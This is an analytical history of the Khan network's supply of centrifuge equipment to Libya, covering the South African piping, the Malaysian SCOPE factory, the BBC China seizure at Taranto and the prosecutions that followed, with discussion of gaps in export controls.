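A centrifuge plant also needs a feed and withdrawal system. This network of pumps, valves, gauges and pipes carries uranium gas into the machines, links them and collects the enriched gas. A South African company, Tradefin Engineering, built one for Libya at Vanderbijlpark, near Johannesburg. The fullest public account is the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, which draws on factory records, court papers and statements to police.

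Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, had worked in South Africa's uranium enrichment programme in the 1980s. According to South Africa's Mail & Guardian (2006), prosecutors described two immigrants as his principals. They were Gerhard Wisser, a German who ran Krisch Engineering, and Daniel Geiges, a Swiss who worked for him. Krisch had imported equipment for the South African nuclear programme in breach of international sanctions. According to the newspaper, prosecutors also said in the charge sheet that Wisser had flow meters for uranium hexafluoride made for India.

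Wisser gave police a rather innocent account of how the project began. He said that over dinner in Dubai in late 1999, Tahir asked whether his company could make "certain pipe work systems". Tahir said they were for a refinery in the Emirates and offered a finder's fee, which came to $1 million. Wisser, who was going through an expensive divorce, did not quite believe the refinery story but was interested in the money. He took Meyer to Dubai a few weeks later, but Tahir refused to meet him.

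Prosecutors said Wisser was in Dubai in July 1999, months before the dinner, for technical discussions with others including Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who acknowledged supplying vacuum pumps to Pakistan in the 1980s. The prosecutors also said it was Geiges who approached Meyer. Wisser had good reason to play down his role, and the Mail & Guardian reports that he later admitted to illegally importing, exporting and manufacturing components. Dawn's *Briton accused of helping Libya build N bomb* says that German prosecutors accused Lerch of arranging the South African contracts and that he denied the charges.

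Work started early in 2000. Tahir paid Meyer directly, and instruments and materials arrived from abroad already paid for. The drawings from Pakistan, an 18-inch stack that Meyer called "the beast", were so poor that Wisser lent him Geiges to improve them. By May 2003 Tradefin had assembled and tested a stainless-steel structure two storeys high. Two visitors who said they were Egyptian spent a week examining it. Staff then took it apart and packed it into eleven 40-foot containers, in the order the buyer would need to open them. A South African official put the weight at 200 tons and the value at about $33 million.

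According to the Los Angeles Times, Tradefin designed the system for 1,000 centrifuges. Libya told the IAEA that its engineers had studied a complete set of supporting equipment for all 10,000 during a training visit to another African country, presumably South Africa. The figures may differ because Tradefin built one section of a larger plant, or because the Libyans described what the whole order was for.

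Meyer's lawyer said that the system stood in an open part of the factory where any visitor could see it. Meyer admitted knowing it was for a nuclear plant but said he did not know in which country. South Africa had been in the NSG since 1995 and had laws that covered the work. The Mail & Guardian reports that prosecutors charged Wisser and Geiges under the Nuclear Energy Act and a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The American authorities named Tradefin to South Africa in December 2003, but police at first found only the records of one imported lathe, although the containers were stacked in a corner of the factory.

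Tradefin's other task was to make the spinning rotors. For this, a Dubai company, Gulf Technical Industries, sent it a flow-forming lathe in late 2000, a type of machine on the NSG's dual-use list. Meyer's lawyer said that Tradefin gave up because the special steel was not available in South Africa. Tradefin returned the lathe to Dubai in December 2001, and investigators later found it in Libya. South Africa did not adopt the NSG's dual-use list, by declaration, until April 2002, but prosecutors maintained that the lathe was already a controlled item when it entered and left the country.

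The Los Angeles Times can be only partly right in suggesting that the Malaysian factory then took over the centrifuges that South Africa could not supply. The factory made stationary aluminium parts, and investigators found no workshop that had succeeded in making the P2's steel rotors. Libya never received any rotating parts for the 10,000 machines.

Tahir, whose statements are the main source for much of this history, told the police that Lerch had tried and failed to obtain pipes from South Africa, although Libya had paid. But the finished system was in Vanderbijlpark when the police published his account. Tahir had been paying Meyer, so he more likely concealed the South African work than lost track of it. He may also have left out other suppliers.

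### Machine Shop 1001

The network also agreed to equip a workshop in Libya itself, called Machine Shop 1001 or Project 1001. Tahir said that it would make components that Libya could not obtain abroad. But according to Albright and Hinderstein, the original plan was for it to make extra centrifuges after the network had delivered the first 10,000, either as replacements or to enlarge the plant. They add that it might also have had to make any part of the original order that proved too difficult to make elsewhere, and the rotors were such a part by the end of 2001.

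Tahir said that Peter Griffin, the British engineer who had supplied Pakistan since the 1970s, drew up the plans. He also said that in about 2001 or 2002 Griffin supplied a lathe, twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to operate it, and provided an Italian-made furnace. The dates suggest that this may be the lathe Tradefin had just sent back to Gulf Technical Industries, the company Griffin had founded. With a flow-forming lathe and a furnace to treat the metal, Libya would have had two of the main tools for making steel rotors. Griffin and his son, who took over the company, both denied any dealings with Libya or with nuclear equipment.

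The IAEA found the workshop at Janzour, next to an institute of Libya's scientific research board. Libya also told the agency that foreign experts had trained Libyan staff in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, in subjects such as welding, heat treatment and computer-controlled machining. None of the courses taught them to assemble or operate a centrifuge.

Most of the workshop's equipment came from or through Spain and Italy and travelled via Dubai. Both European countries had belonged to the NSG for over a decade, but Albright and Hinderstein note that some of the machines were not on the dual-use list. The machines were good enough for centrifuge work because the network also supplied detailed manufacturing instructions. Some exports may therefore not have needed a Spanish or Italian licence. A catch-all control would have applied only if the exporter or the government knew that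 the customer in Dubai was buying for a nuclear programme in Libya.

### Members and non-members

A common reading of the Khan affair is that the trade grew in countries outside the suppliers' group. Joshua Pollack offers a version of this view in Arms Control Wonk's *Malaysia and the Bomb* (2010), arguing that it is too late to concentrate on countries like Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. He describes the map of Libya's centrifuge suppliers as "more NAM than OECD" (the NAM, or Non-Aligned Movement, is made up mostly of developing countries, and the OECD mainly of rich ones).

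Pollack's list has eight countries, including Singapore, which he added later. Five belong to the NAM and three to the OECD. The IAEA's longer list adds Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain, which are all in the OECD, and Liechtenstein, which is in neither group. Of the 13 countries on that list, seven are in the OECD and five in the NAM. Eight of the 13 belonged to the NSG by the end of 2000, including South Africa, which was also in the NAM.

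Where figures exist, the value of the work is a better guide than the number of countries, because one country may have supplied a single furnace and another a factory. The equipment at Tradefin was worth about $33 million by the official estimate. The Malaysian order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the exchange rate of the time, and covered up to 15 per cent of the parts Libya needed. Although an official's valuation is not the same as a contract price, the first figure is about ten times the second. There are no comparable figures for Turkey, so nobody can calculate the full share of the work done inside the NSG. On the evidence available, that share was probably more than half by value, and it included the motors, the converters, the piping and most of the machine tools.

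People from NSG states also did important work in countries outside the group. A Swiss consultant supervised the Malaysian production, and a Briton founded the Dubai company that handled the lathe. Few export laws at the time covered what a citizen arranged or supervised abroad.

Dubai is the best argument for blaming the gap outside the group. The Turkish electrical equipment, the Swiss parts and the machines for Janzour all went through it, and the false certificates worked because nobody there checked them. A working control system in the Emirates could have interrupted several supply lines at once, whereas better enforcement in South Africa would have stopped only Tradefin.

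Blackford stresses both problems, citing Malaysia, which was outside the NSG, and South Africa, which was a member but failed to enforce its own rules. The Libyan order supports his view. It gives good reason to extend controls to places like Dubai, but no reason to think the network avoided NSG members, since it placed its most valuable known manufacturing contract in a member state.

The lack of an enrichment industry was an even poorer guide to which countries could be exempted. Of the eleven countries in the table, only Pakistan and Germany had one in 2000. An exemption for countries without one would have covered the other nine, including South Africa, which had closed its enrichment plants but still had engineers like Meyer who knew how to build the equipment.

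## The Malaysian factory, 2001 to 2003

An exemption for states without an enrichment industry would have covered Malaysia. Yet by August 2003 a new workshop at Shah Alam, outside Kuala Lumpur, had made and shipped tens of thousands of centrifuge parts. The workshop belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of Scomi Group, which served the oil industry.

The main source on the factory is the Royal Malaysia Police's press release of February 2004, which needs careful reading. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* (2005), the largest shareholder in the parent group was Kamaluddin Abdullah, whose father was prime minister during the investigation. The prime minister told investigators to proceed "without fear or favor", but parts of the release read like a defence of the company and the country. Company papers, a Swiss court case and the factory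 managers' remarks to reporters provide some check on it.

### Why Malaysia

After Tahir gave up his plan to make components in Turkey, he proposed that SCOPE make parts for the petroleum and gas industry and send them to Dubai. The network had already worked out what such a workshop would need. The police found a short note, apparently signed by Peter Griffin and dated 10 March 2001, recommending machinery that included a British machining centre of the model SCOPE later installed.

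The company was then called Prisma Wibawa and had no production facility. It took the SCOPE name in December 2001, according to company registry records cited in *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks* (Salisbury, 2018). The police said SCOPE built the factory to fill Tahir's order, according to a Taipei Times (2004) report on a press visit to Shah Alam. In their release two weeks later, the police described the order as a one-off outside the firm's core business. Both statements may be true, but the earlier one better explains why the factory existed.

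Tahir's reasons for preferring Malaysia are not on record, though his wife was Malaysian. An unnamed Malaysian official told reporters that Khan had visited the country several times, once for Tahir's wedding. SCOPE's manager, Che Lokman Che Omar, said up to 30 other companies in Malaysia could have machined the same parts. According to the police, no Malaysian law controlled the export of such parts.

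Those 30 companies are a reason to think personal ties mattered most. If Tahir had wanted only skilled machining under a weak law, he could have hired a firm that already had the machines. Instead he chose a firm with none, whose factory his associates could equip and supervise themselves. An established engineering firm might also have employed people who asked what the parts were for. Salisbury likewise concludes that personal connections and a country's level of development often matter as much as lax rules. Albright and Hinderstein put more weight on ignorance. They argue that the network looked for places with enough industry to do the work but little nuclear knowledge or poor export laws, where people would be "oblivious or indifferent" to what they were making.

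The factory took shape quickly, with about seventeen months between Griffin's note and the first consignment for which a packing list survives. A government that had exempted Malaysia in 2000 because the country had no such industry would have had to notice the change within that time.

### A consultant who kept the drawings

SCOPE had about 30 permanent staff. The contract, worth about RM13 million, was for a single production run. Che Lokman said that 15 Malaysian contract workers did the job and left when it was finished.

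Most of the machines came through one Swiss family, the Tinners. Friedrich Tinner, who supplied the network from Switzerland, and a company owned by his son Marco arranged the purchase of computer-controlled machine tools from Britain and France. SCOPE bought two Taiwanese machines from local agents. Friedrich's other son, Urs, installed the equipment and supervised production. According to the police, he became SCOPE's full-time technical consultant in April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation, after Griffin proved unsuitable.

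Urs Tinner was probably involved earlier. A delivery note from November 2001 names him as the contact for one of the company's metal purchases. *Pakistani Said to Have Given Libya Uranium* (Bonner, Smith and colleagues, 2004) cites a statement by his brother Marco that Urs had worked at the factory for about three years, but the factory was barely two years old when Urs left.

He tried to keep the drawings to himself. Staff told the police that he took back each drawing once they had finished the component, and that he erased drawings from the factory's computer. They accepted his explanation that he was protecting trade secrets, which was believable because customers of a contract machine shop often own the designs and do not want competitors to copy them. In October 2003, the month Italian authorities seized a cargo of SCOPE's parts at Taranto, he left, taking the computer's hard disk and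 his personnel file. American and British intelligence officers briefed the Malaysian police on 10 November. Che Lokman said that officers first came to the factory only two or three weeks before the reporters visited in early February.

Marco's statement also claimed that Urs had no information about the end user or purpose of the goods. But according to Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, Friedrich, Marco and Urs Tinner admitted in a Swiss court in 2012 that they had knowingly helped Libya's nuclear weapons programme, partly through work in Malaysia. The judges presented evidence that Tahir had paid the family 22.5 million Swiss francs. This was several times the value of the SCOPE contract, though it also covered goods the Tinners made elsewhere.

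By the last months of production the Tinners were also working for the CIA. Their contract with one of its front companies is dated 18 June 2003, and SCOPE's last shipment left in August. Some press reports date Urs's recruitment to as early as 2000, and he has said that he falsified some components. But in papers from March 2002 he insisted on good metal, which is evidence against his sabotaging the work by then. Even if the CIA recruited him only in June 2003, it very probably knew about the factory nearly five months before it told the Malaysian police.

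### Metal from Singapore

SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes from Bikar Metal, a Singapore subsidiary of a German metal supplier. The police wrote that the purchase did not make the staff suspicious because the metal was not a controlled item.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces a few of several hundred papers, which show how far the metal travelled. In early March 2002, Bikar's Singapore office asked a Swiss broker for a discount because about 20 per cent of the delivered tubes, made by a Russian company, were of poor quality. SCOPE had checked the tubes and, at Urs Tinner's request, sent Bikar 15 drawings recording the defects.

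Russian tubes reached Malaysia through a Swiss broker and the Singapore office of a German company. Russia, Switzerland and Germany all belonged to the NSG, but unlisted aluminium normally needed no licence. An order from a Malaysian engineering firm would not have suggested centrifuges.

One invoice contradicts the police account. In June 2002 Bikar billed Urs Tinner at SCOPE for ordinary aluminium and for high-strength tubes intended for P1 rotors. The tubes' alloy is on the dual-use lists, and exporters usually need a licence for it. The police may not have seen the invoice, or they may have considered only the metal that SCOPE machined itself, since another company nearby made the rotors. Singapore was outside the NSG, so the legality of the sale there depended on Singapore's own rules. According to Albright and Rietz, nobody prosecuted the man who then ran Bikar's Singapore office.

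The delivery note of November 2001 shows Malaysia in another role. Prisma Wibawa bought aluminium for P2 motor housings and had it sent to a workshop in Switzerland. The workshop made the housings and shipped them to Turkey, where another part of the network inserted the motors. A Swiss workshop hardly needed a Malaysian company to buy aluminium for it, so buying through Prisma Wibawa probably helped to hide the real customer. The metal may never have entered Malaysia. If it did not, the company acted much like a broker, and a Malaysian control that applied only to exports would not have covered the purchase.

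### Four shipments, or perhaps five

According to the police, SCOPE made four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, all to Aryash Trading Company. The police also attached a packing list dated 1 August 2002, four months before the first of these shipments. It was addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, the company Griffin had founded, but on Urs Tinner's instructions the goods went to a third Dubai firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. Either SCOPE made at least five shipments or one of the dates is wrong. Scomi Group told reporters that all four shipments had gone to Gulf Technical Industries.

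The police also gave inconsistent counts of the types of component SCOPE made, with 14 in one paragraph and 12 in another. Fourteen is the better figure, because Che Lokman and Scomi Group both gave it and it also appears in an American study that Dawn summarised in 2004. Che Lokman told reporters that the parts were made of stainless steel and aluminium, but the police mentioned only aluminium.

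The consignees matter more than the miscounts because they were all believable buyers. A Malaysian customs officer who looked at the papers would have seen metal parts going to a trading company, an industrial supplier or a maker of electrical equipment. The network took less care in Dubai. Its associates there usually repacked goods, but the parts found on the BBC China were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, which tied them to Shah Alam.

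### What 2,208 casings were worth

The police listed nine kinds of parts from the five containers seized at Taranto. The last column of the table shows the quantity of each part divided by the 10,000 centrifuges Libya ordered, assuming one of each part per centrifuge.

| Part, as the police named it | Number seized | Share of a 10,000-machine plant, at one a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Casing | 2,208 | 22% |
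| Molecular pump | 2,208 | 22% |
| Crash ring | 2,208 | 22% |
| Top end | 1,680 | 17% |
| Stationary tube | 1,056 | 11% |
| Top spacer | 608 | 6% |
| Clamp holder | 400 | 4% |
| Flange | 4,525 | 45% |
| Positioner | 10,549 | 105% |

At one casing per machine, the 2,208 casings would serve about 22 per cent of the plant. The cargo held the same number of pumps, crash rings and casings, so these parts were apparently packed in sets. The positioners are harder to interpret, because they would be enough either for the whole plant, with a few hundred spare, or for fewer machines that each needed several. If every machine needed at least one of each part in the table, the cargo contained complete sets for only 400 machines. Libya may have been able to assemble more sets with parts from earlier shipments.

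The list also helps in estimating the size of the contract. SCOPE's share of Libya's order was up to 15 per cent of about a million components, or about 150,000 parts. That is close to the 140,000 parts needed to supply 10,000 machines with one each of 14 types. On this estimate, the 25,442 seized parts were about a sixth of the contract. SCOPE would have earned roughly RM90 (about $24) a part, so the price alone was little reason to suspect a secret weapons programme.

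Nobody could have enriched uranium with these parts alone. The police correctly stressed that SCOPE neither made rotating components nor knew how to, so the Council on Foreign Relations was wrong to describe the cargo as 1,000 centrifuges. But the police understated Malaysia's manufacturing capability. They wrote that no factory in the country could make a complete centrifuge, without mentioning that a company in the same district made aluminium rotors, which are rotating components, for Libya's 200 P1s.

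### The police's defence of SCOPE

The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. They first argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty covered nuclear materials and had "no control over nuclear equipments such as centrifuge components". This is wrong, since Article III.2 names equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process or produce such material. Blackford writes that no member of the Zangger Committee could plausibly deny that the phrase covers centrifuge components. But Malaysia was not a member and the treaty contains no list of such equipment, so he accepts that Malaysia could "plausibly argue" that it had kept its commitments. That is generous to Malaysia, because although the treaty's wording is vague about borderline goods, a casing made to a centrifuge drawing is not one of them.

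The police had a stronger argument about the Additional Protocol, because Malaysia had not signed it and therefore owed the IAEA no reports on exports. They also claimed, wrongly as Blackford shows, that the protocol would not have applied anyway because the parts were "basic components" and not a complete centrifuge. Under the protocol, Malaysia would not have had to declare the manufacture of these parts, but it would have had to report their export. A report on a shipment in December 2002 would have been due by the beginning of March 2003, seven months before the seizure. But Malaysia could have reported only what it knew, and no law required SCOPE to tell the government anything.

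The police wrote that the Atomic Energy Licensing Act had no provision for controlling such components. Malaysia did require permits to export what the company's spokeswoman, Rohaida Ali Badaruddin, called "sensitive items", but she said SCOPE had not applied for one because nothing about the order seemed unusual. The company did not check its customers or ask how they would use its products, and it relied on a contract clause that indemnified it against illegal activity. She said it would have no reason to refuse the same order again. Her attitude was alarming, but the police agreed with her about the law. Malaysia did not pass a strategic trade law until 2010.

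Finally, the police wrote that most of the people involved were Europeans whose governments had joined the NSG and signed the Additional Protocol. They added that Bikar should have informed the German government and the IAEA if the metal was on a control list. The complaint about Europe has some merit, because the supervisor, the network's drawings, most of the machines and all the metal came from abroad. But NSG members license goods that leave their own territory, and the finished parts left from Malaysia. The police themselves had also found that the metal was uncontrolled, in which case Bikar had nothing to report.

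### Parts that could have been an ashtray

The police showed photographs of the seized parts to specialists at the Atomic Energy Licensing Board, Malaysia's nuclear regulator, and at the national nuclear research institute. Both groups had difficulty confirming that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. "These parts could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components," the board wrote. It said that nobody could tell definitely what they were for without knowing much more about the assembly.

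The factory's managers had said much the same. Che Lokman told the Taipei Times that the parts looked normal to him and that he had made many that were more difficult. Rohaida held up a polished piece of metal and said it could be an ashtray. But American and European officials told the newspaper that the components were highly sophisticated and had few uses outside enrichment.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a photograph shows the shape of a part but little about its precision or material, and the Malaysian specialists had no centrifuge design to compare it with. People who know the designs can recognise them. When IAEA inspectors first saw Iran's centrifuges in February 2003, they immediately identified the design as Dutch, according to Albright and Hinderstein. It helped that they saw whole machines, but they also had experience that nobody at the Malaysian regulator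 was likely to have. Malaysia lacked such people largely because it had no enrichment industry. The absence of that industry would have justified exempting Malaysia from controls, but it also made the country less likely to notice when centrifuge work began there.

The casings were made for centrifuges and only looked like parts for something else, so the police's term "dual-use" fits the lathe that cut them better. An inspector would have needed the drawings to prove what the casings were for, and Urs Tinner had removed them. The packing lists might have been more useful than photographs. Exactly 2,208 each of casings, pumps and rings suggest more than two thousand identical machines, and an official could have asked the company what kind of oil equipment they were for.

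### What a catch-all control would have needed

No Malaysian control list covered the parts, so the country's best chance of stopping the shipments would have been a catch-all control, triggered either by what SCOPE knew or by notice from the government.

A catch-all control that applies only to exporters who know the end use would probably not have covered SCOPE's managers. The police found that they did not know the real purpose of the goods, and Albright and Hinderstein also write that the owners "seemed unaware" of it. Urs Tinner did know, but he was a consultant for the network and was very unlikely to apply for a licence. A stricter catch-all, which also covers exporters with good reason to be suspicious, might have covered the company, because its staff had seen a consultant erase technical drawings and send goods to a firm other than the one on the packing list. But SCOPE never asked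 about end use, so it may not have become suspicious.

Notice from the government would have been more promising. Blackford writes that officials using a catch-all need specific information about the end user, an understanding of what the item can do, and the political will to stop it. Germany had all three when it stopped the aluminium tubing bound for North Korea. Malaysia had no information until 10 November 2003, about three months after the last shipment, and even then its specialists could not identify the parts. The government would also have needed the political will to halt an order at a company linked to the son of one of the country's leading politicians.

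Joining the NSG would not have guaranteed that Malaysia stopped the exports. The group did not agree until May 2004 that all its members should adopt catch-all controls, although many already had them. Membership would have committed Malaysia to control the parts as trigger-list items, because they were especially designed for centrifuges. SCOPE would then have needed a licence, but only Tahir and Tinner knew enough about the parts to say so. If an official had asked for an end-user certificate, Tahir could have supplied a false one, as the network did elsewhere.

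With a catch-all control in force, a tip-off might have changed the outcome. By June 2003 at the latest, the CIA was paying the family of the man who supervised production. If it had warned Kuala Lumpur, the August shipment would have needed a licence. But the CIA might well have kept quiet, because a warning could have exposed its source and alerted the rest of the network. The earlier shipments would probably have gone through under any law Malaysia was likely to have at the time. An export control law would still have given the police a charge to bring against Tahir, whom Malaysia instead detained without trial as a threat to national security.

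## The seizure of the BBC China and the prosecutions, 2003 to 2012

SCOPE's last consignment left Malaysia for Dubai in August 2003. Early in October, Italian authorities found parts from SCOPE's factory on a German-owned cargo ship, the BBC China, in the port of Taranto. RUSI identifies them as the factory's fourth shipment. The seizure helped expose the network and set off criminal investigations in several countries. Most of those investigations ended in light punishment or none.

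### From Dubai to Taranto

American agencies had put Khan under electronic surveillance in 2000, according to The Washington Times (2004), and their intercepts showed that he had contacts from Southeast Asia to Europe. By the summer of 2003 the CIA was also paying the Tinners.

Accounts differ on how the agencies found this cargo. The Washington Times credits an intercept concerning Khan and Tahir that reached the US National Security Agency in early October. A press account reproduced by OODA Loop describes spy satellites following the parts from Malaysia to Dubai after the CIA had penetrated the factory. According to Time (2011), Urs Tinner said on Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off the authorities about a delivery. All three accounts could be true. Satellite images could not show which containers on a Dubai quay held centrifuge parts, so the agencies probably also needed an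 informant or an intercepted conversation.

Tahir had five containers loaded onto the BBC China in Dubai, and according to the OODA Loop account somebody relabelled the goods "used machinery". DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that American and British intelligence knew the ship would leave a Gulf state with the parts on board. They let it sail, perhaps because they did not trust a port where Tahir had worked for years and whose government had no strategic goods law.

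After the ship passed through the Suez Canal, the German authorities and its owner arranged for it to change course, and a US Navy vessel escorted it to Italy. The Swiss federal criminal court's judgment in the Tinner case, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (Bundesstrafgericht, 2012), says the ship was stopped on 3 October. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) dates the search at Taranto and the removal of the five containers to 4 October. The ship had been less than two days from Libya, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*.

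Intelligence agencies had found the shipment, and customs officers in Malaysia and Dubai had let it pass. The officers' failure to stop it is weak evidence of what they could have done with a warning, because the agencies withheld their information from Malaysia until after the seizure. On 10 November, more than five weeks after the search, CIA and MI6 officers visited the head of the Malaysian police's Special Branch. They named Tahir and SCOPE, asked for help, and said there was "intense interest in this matter" at the top of both governments. The police briefed the prime minister three days later.

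### What the searchers missed

The ship carried other cargo for Libya besides the five containers. Tahir told the Malaysian police that this included Gunas Jireh's castings and dynamo from Turkey, which went on to Libya. The Swiss court likewise found that part of the cargo escaped notice and arrived on the same ship. Tahir also said that about two weeks after the search he sent electrical equipment through Dubai on behalf of Selim Alguadis, his other Turkish supplier, and that it reached Libya.

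The police called this "surprising" and "unusual", and suggested treating the action against the ship with scepticism. They had an interest in saying so, since their report complained that Malaysia was taking blame that belonged to Europeans. A simpler explanation is that the searchers had information about five containers and took those. The later consignment is harder to excuse, because by then Western governments knew who Tahir was and which port he used.

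Libya was by then cooperating with inspectors, and it told the IAEA about the Turkish container that arrived late, in March 2004. Speaking to Reuters, the former weapons inspector David Albright called the shipment a shining example of the "failure of export controls", according to Business Recorder. A diplomat expected more such orders to turn up.

The seizure stopped a much larger delivery. Tahir told investigators that the piping system built in South Africa was ready to ship in 2003 and was meant to travel through Jordan. The network then considered flying it to Libya from within Africa, but dropped the idea after the BBC China was stopped. According to the Mail & Guardian, somebody in South Africa allegedly received a text message saying that "the bird must be destroyed, feathers and all". Nobody destroyed the system, and police seized it in September 2004.

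The Swiss judges also credited the seizure with Libya's decision in December 2003 to give up its weapons programmes. The seizure probably hastened a decision that Libya was already considering. HeraldNet reports that secret talks with the United States and Britain had begun six months earlier, but that Libya had not set a date for their experts to visit. The experts were in Libya within two weeks of the seizure.

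### The Proliferation Security Initiative

American officials gave much of the credit for the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which President Bush had launched in May 2003. Its members cooperate to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related goods. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the Libyan cargo.

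John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, disagreed. He told Boese, in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and came out of earlier work on the Khan network. A foreign official familiar with the operation said the same. In late May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, was still calling the seizure a PSI success, and wrongly said that the cargo came from North Korea. Days later she said only that the initiative had provided the "framework for action". Kerr (2005) pointed out this change in *PSI Lacks Sweet Libya Skills*. Another State Department official, Stephen Rademaker, argued that when several members work together, no one can say whether an operation belongs to the PSI.

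Wolf's account fits the dates better, because the surveillance of Khan began three years before the PSI. The PSI also created no new legal powers, and Germany had stopped such cargoes before it existed. Germany and Italy were both members, which may have helped them make the arrangements faster, but the PSI could not have been the source of the information about which ship to stop.

### The outcomes

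Albright and Rietz estimate that the network had more than 50 key people. According to Time, none of the network's members was in prison by September 2011. The table lists outcomes for the main figures and countries up to 2012.

| Country | Person | Charge | Sentence | Time served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | B.S.A. Tahir | None; detained as a security threat | None | About four years without trial |
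| United Arab Emirates | Nobody known | None known | None | None |
| South Africa | Gerhard Wisser | Export control offences; pleaded guilty | 18 years | Mostly house arrest |
| South Africa | Daniel Geiges | Part in the smuggling ring; plea agreement | 13 years, suspended | Mostly house arrest |
| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner | Aiding the manufacture of nuclear weapons; pleaded guilty | 2 years, suspended, and a fine | 5 months before trial |
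| Switzerland | Marco Tinner | The same, and forgery; pleaded guilty | 3 years 5 months and a fine | 3 years 4 months before trial |
| Switzerland | Urs Tinner | Aiding the manufacture of nuclear weapons; pleaded guilty | 4 years 2 months | 4 years 2 months before trial |
| Germany | Gotthard Lerch | Export control offences; pleaded guilty | 5½ years and a payment of €3.5 million | 22 months before trial |
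| Turkey | Several suspects | Case unfinished in 2012 | None | None known |
| Pakistan | A.Q. Khan | None; pardoned | None | About five years of house arrest |

These outcomes had different causes. Some conduct broke no law in the country where it happened, and a new export law helps only in those cases. In other cases, prosecutors had a law but could not get the evidence, or governments were protecting an intelligence operation or the suspect himself.

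### No offence to charge

Malaysia is the clearest case of a state that lacked a law to prosecute under. Its police concluded in February 2004 that the exports were legal, so prosecutors had nothing to charge Tahir with. In May the government instead sent him to a detention camp under the Internal Security Act, which allowed indefinite detention without trial. Dawn reported that the deputy internal security minister, Noh Omar, called Tahir's activities "illegal at an international level" and said they had exposed Malaysia to possible attack or economic sanctions. Noh also said that Tahir had arranged for Libyans from the nuclear programme to train secretly in Malaysia.

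The home minister defended the detention on similar grounds in 2008. He told parliament that the network could have put Malaysia in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Malaysiakini's *Tahir's arrest averted economic sanctions*. His claim contradicted the police's reading of the treaty in 2004.

Tahir left detention on 6 June 2008, the Taipei Times reported. He had to report to the police every week and needed permission to go out at night, according to Lanka Business Online. President Bush had called him the network's "chief financial officer and money launderer". He spent about as long in custody as Urs Tinner but was never tried. SCOPE's managers weren't charged either. Political protection may have played a part, since the firm was linked to the prime minister's son, but the gap in the law is enough to explain the outcome.

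No prosecution in the United Arab Emirates is publicly known, although Tahir ran the Libyan order from Dubai and the false labels were added there. The gap in UAE law explains why nobody was charged with exporting centrifuge parts. It explains less fully why nobody was charged over the false labels, since lying to customs about a cargo is an offence in most countries, with or without a strategic goods law.

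According to Time, British prosecutors could not charge Peter Griffin, a Briton, because British customs had approved his sales. He denied knowing that the work was for enrichment.

### Evidence that stayed abroad

Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate* lists a treason law and two export control laws that German prosecutors could use against Gotthard Lerch, the engineer who helped to arrange the South African piping. One of the export control laws, the War Weapons Control Act, allowed up to 15 years in prison. But Lerch was living in Switzerland, which extradited him only on condition that Germany drop the treason charge.

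Lerch's first trial, in Mannheim, collapsed in 2006. DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* says the court found that the government had withheld documents. BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?* says the judges threw out testimony in which Tahir claimed that Lerch had received €28 million. The two reports are compatible. Malaysia would not let Tahir travel to Germany, according to Time, and German law did not admit a written statement from a witness the defence could not question.

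Lerch's second trial, in Stuttgart, ended in October 2008 with a plea agreement. The US Consulate Frankfurt's cable *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008) explains why the prosecutors settled. They had sent fifteen requests for help abroad, and only Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Malaysia had responded properly. The United States and Britain were among those that answered partly or not at all. South Africa's refusal hurt the case most, because much of the evidence was there. Yet South Africa had described Lerch's role to the IAEA in September 2007, according to BASIC. Lerch had to pay €3.5 million, the court's estimate of his earnings and an eighth of the sum Tahir had named.

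In South Africa, prosecutors had the factory, eleven containers of equipment and testimony from the factory's owner, Johan Meyer, who had become a state witness. They also wanted American experts. Time reports that the US government insisted on a closed trial, which South African law did not allow, and that prosecutors came to fear their case was too weak. They reached plea agreements with Wisser and with Geiges, who was seriously ill with cancer. Albright and Rietz write that the actual punishment was five years of conditional imprisonment, mostly house arrest. A stricter export law would have made no difference, since both men pleaded guilty under the existing one.

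In December 2005 a Dutch court convicted Henk Slebos, a businessman who had sent graphite, bearings and other goods without licences to a buyer linked to Khan's laboratory. The court sentenced him to a year in prison, with eight months suspended, and fined him and his companies €197,500 (Slijper, 2005, *Key Khan network middleman convicted*). His case was simpler than the others because the goods had left from the Netherlands, so prosecutors depended far less on other governments. Since he still served little time, better evidence against others in the network might have led to more convictions but not to long sentences.

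### The Tinner files

The Swiss case against Friedrich Tinner and his sons suffered most from intelligence interests. Swiss law, however, punished aiding the manufacture of nuclear weapons with up to ten years in prison, and it covered acts by Swiss citizens abroad that violated a treaty binding on Switzerland. The court could therefore convict the Tinners for work in Malaysia that the Malaysian police considered legal. A supplier's home country can sometimes close a gap in a hub's law like this, if it can prove the case.

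The Swiss government made it much harder to prosecute the Tinners. In August 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, refused to let prosecutors pursue them for working with a foreign intelligence service. In November it ordered the destruction of the seized files, although the justice ministry had warned that the case would probably collapse without them. The ministry wrote in a paper that the United States was pressing Switzerland to either hand over the data or destroy it completely. Albright and Rietz put the loss at about 900,000 files. Police destroyed the last of them in June 2008, under IAEA supervision.

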